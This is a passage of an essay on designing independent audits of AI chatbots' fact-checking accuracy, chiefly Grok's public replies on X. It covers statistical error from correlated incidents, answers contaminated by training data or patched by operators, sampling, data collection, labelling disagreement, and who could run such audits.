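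An auditor learns less from incidents that come from the same event than from unrelated ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with sets of 100 maths problems. A small model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one set to another when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. Similarly, ten fake videos from one war may all test much the same weakness.

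The usual formula for this effect multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*V* − 1)*ρ*), where *V* is the number of incidents per event and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same event. With ten incidents per event and a correlation of 0.3, the error nearly doubles. The correlation may be much lower. Qiu estimated it at about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project, which would raise the error by only 15%. An auditor can estimate the correlation from a pilot, and should report the number of groups as well as the number of questions, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises.

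These formulas help with planning, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that error bars based on them can mislead with fewer than a few hundred data points. If an assistant answers all 50 questions correctly, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though an assistant with a 5% error rate would do that about 8% of the time.

NPR's test gave each chatbot 30 questions. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 points, or 11 if the two questions about each story always succeed or fail together. This sample is large enough to show that a chatbot debunks most such stories, but too small to rank two chatbots that are a few points apart. Full Fact's ten weeks of daily questions produce about 70 answers to each question, which is very good for measuring consistency, but the 22 questions its staff marked are a small sample for measuring accuracy.

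Assistant B's apparent bias may not be real either. Only 15 true claims suit each side, so the standard error of the 8-point difference could be as high as 8.5 points. It would take about 70 true claims on each side for that difference to equal two standard errors. An audit therefore needs many more claims to detect political bias than to measure overall accuracy.

### What gets in the way

An incident becomes easier for a model to handle once the training data covers it. Morgan Wack told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once those articles enter the training data. Companies can also fix the responses to individual questions. After NPR shared the questions that Bing's AI summaries had failed, those questions no longer produced a summary, and Google said it had already updated some of its answers. Such fixes help users, but they may not make the assistant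 any better at handling the next false story.

An auditor should add new incidents in every round and keep the questions secret until the round ends. Comparing scores on old and new incidents would show how much an assistant relies on having seen the answer. Publishing the questions, answers and labels afterwards lets others check the audit without giving operators advance notice.

Well-known failures are also a poor sample of what people ask. Most of the famous Grok incidents involve pictures or videos, but Wack and Warren found that only 5% of the questions Grok answered were about whether an image or video was authentic, while almost 90% were about whether a stated claim was true. An audit should report one score for a random sample of real questions, to estimate how often the assistant is wrong, and a separate score for a set of difficult incidents, to show how it performs when a mistake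 could do the most harm.

A replay usually has to use the developer version, which may behave differently from the live bot, as Renault and colleagues found with Grok. The auditor can ask both versions the same new questions on the same day. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, only those from the live bot should count as evidence about public replies. Operators change models with little notice, so every score needs a date and, if possible, a version number.

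Public replies are hard to collect in full. Wack and Warren began with an export from Sprinklr, a commercial service for monitoring social media, and recovered Grok's reply to only 75.3% of the questions. Some questions had no reply on record, others had an ambiguous record, and for 3,655 nobody had tried to retrieve one. Auditors should save replies within minutes of posting, because if an operator deletes its bot's worst replies, a later collection will make the bot look better than it was.

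Even when every reply is saved, people still have to agree on what each one says and whether it is right. Claude and the human checkers put only 74% of Grok's replies in the same category when "mixed" and "declined" were options. Professional fact-checkers disagree too, so the audit should report a separate score for incidents on which they all agree and let operators challenge labels before publication. Google complained that many of NPR's "failed" answers contained useful context and links. Some challenges like that might succeed and improve the audit.

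### Who could run the audit

Full Fact argues that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework". It cites the head of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC that there was broad agreement on using independent auditors with access to the companies' systems. Although Full Fact's staff can label incidents and already mark chatbots' answers, a university team would be a better choice to do the scoring, because fact-checkers may lose readers to the assistants they are judging. Fact-checkers from several countries and with different political reputations could supply the labels.

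The auditor still needs help from the operator, xAI, because only xAI can run the @grok bot on saved evidence with the same instructions and software it uses on X. But the auditor should choose the incidents and publish the results whether or not xAI likes them.

No law appears to require this kind of audit. The closest is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms, including X, assess risks to public debate and elections and pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. An auditor could reasonably include Grok's public replies among those risks, but the act sets no test of the replies' accuracy. The act also lets approved researchers request platform data to study these risks, which could give them a more complete set of replies than a commercial export. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most powerful models for large-scale risks,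 but not to measure how well a bot settles arguments.
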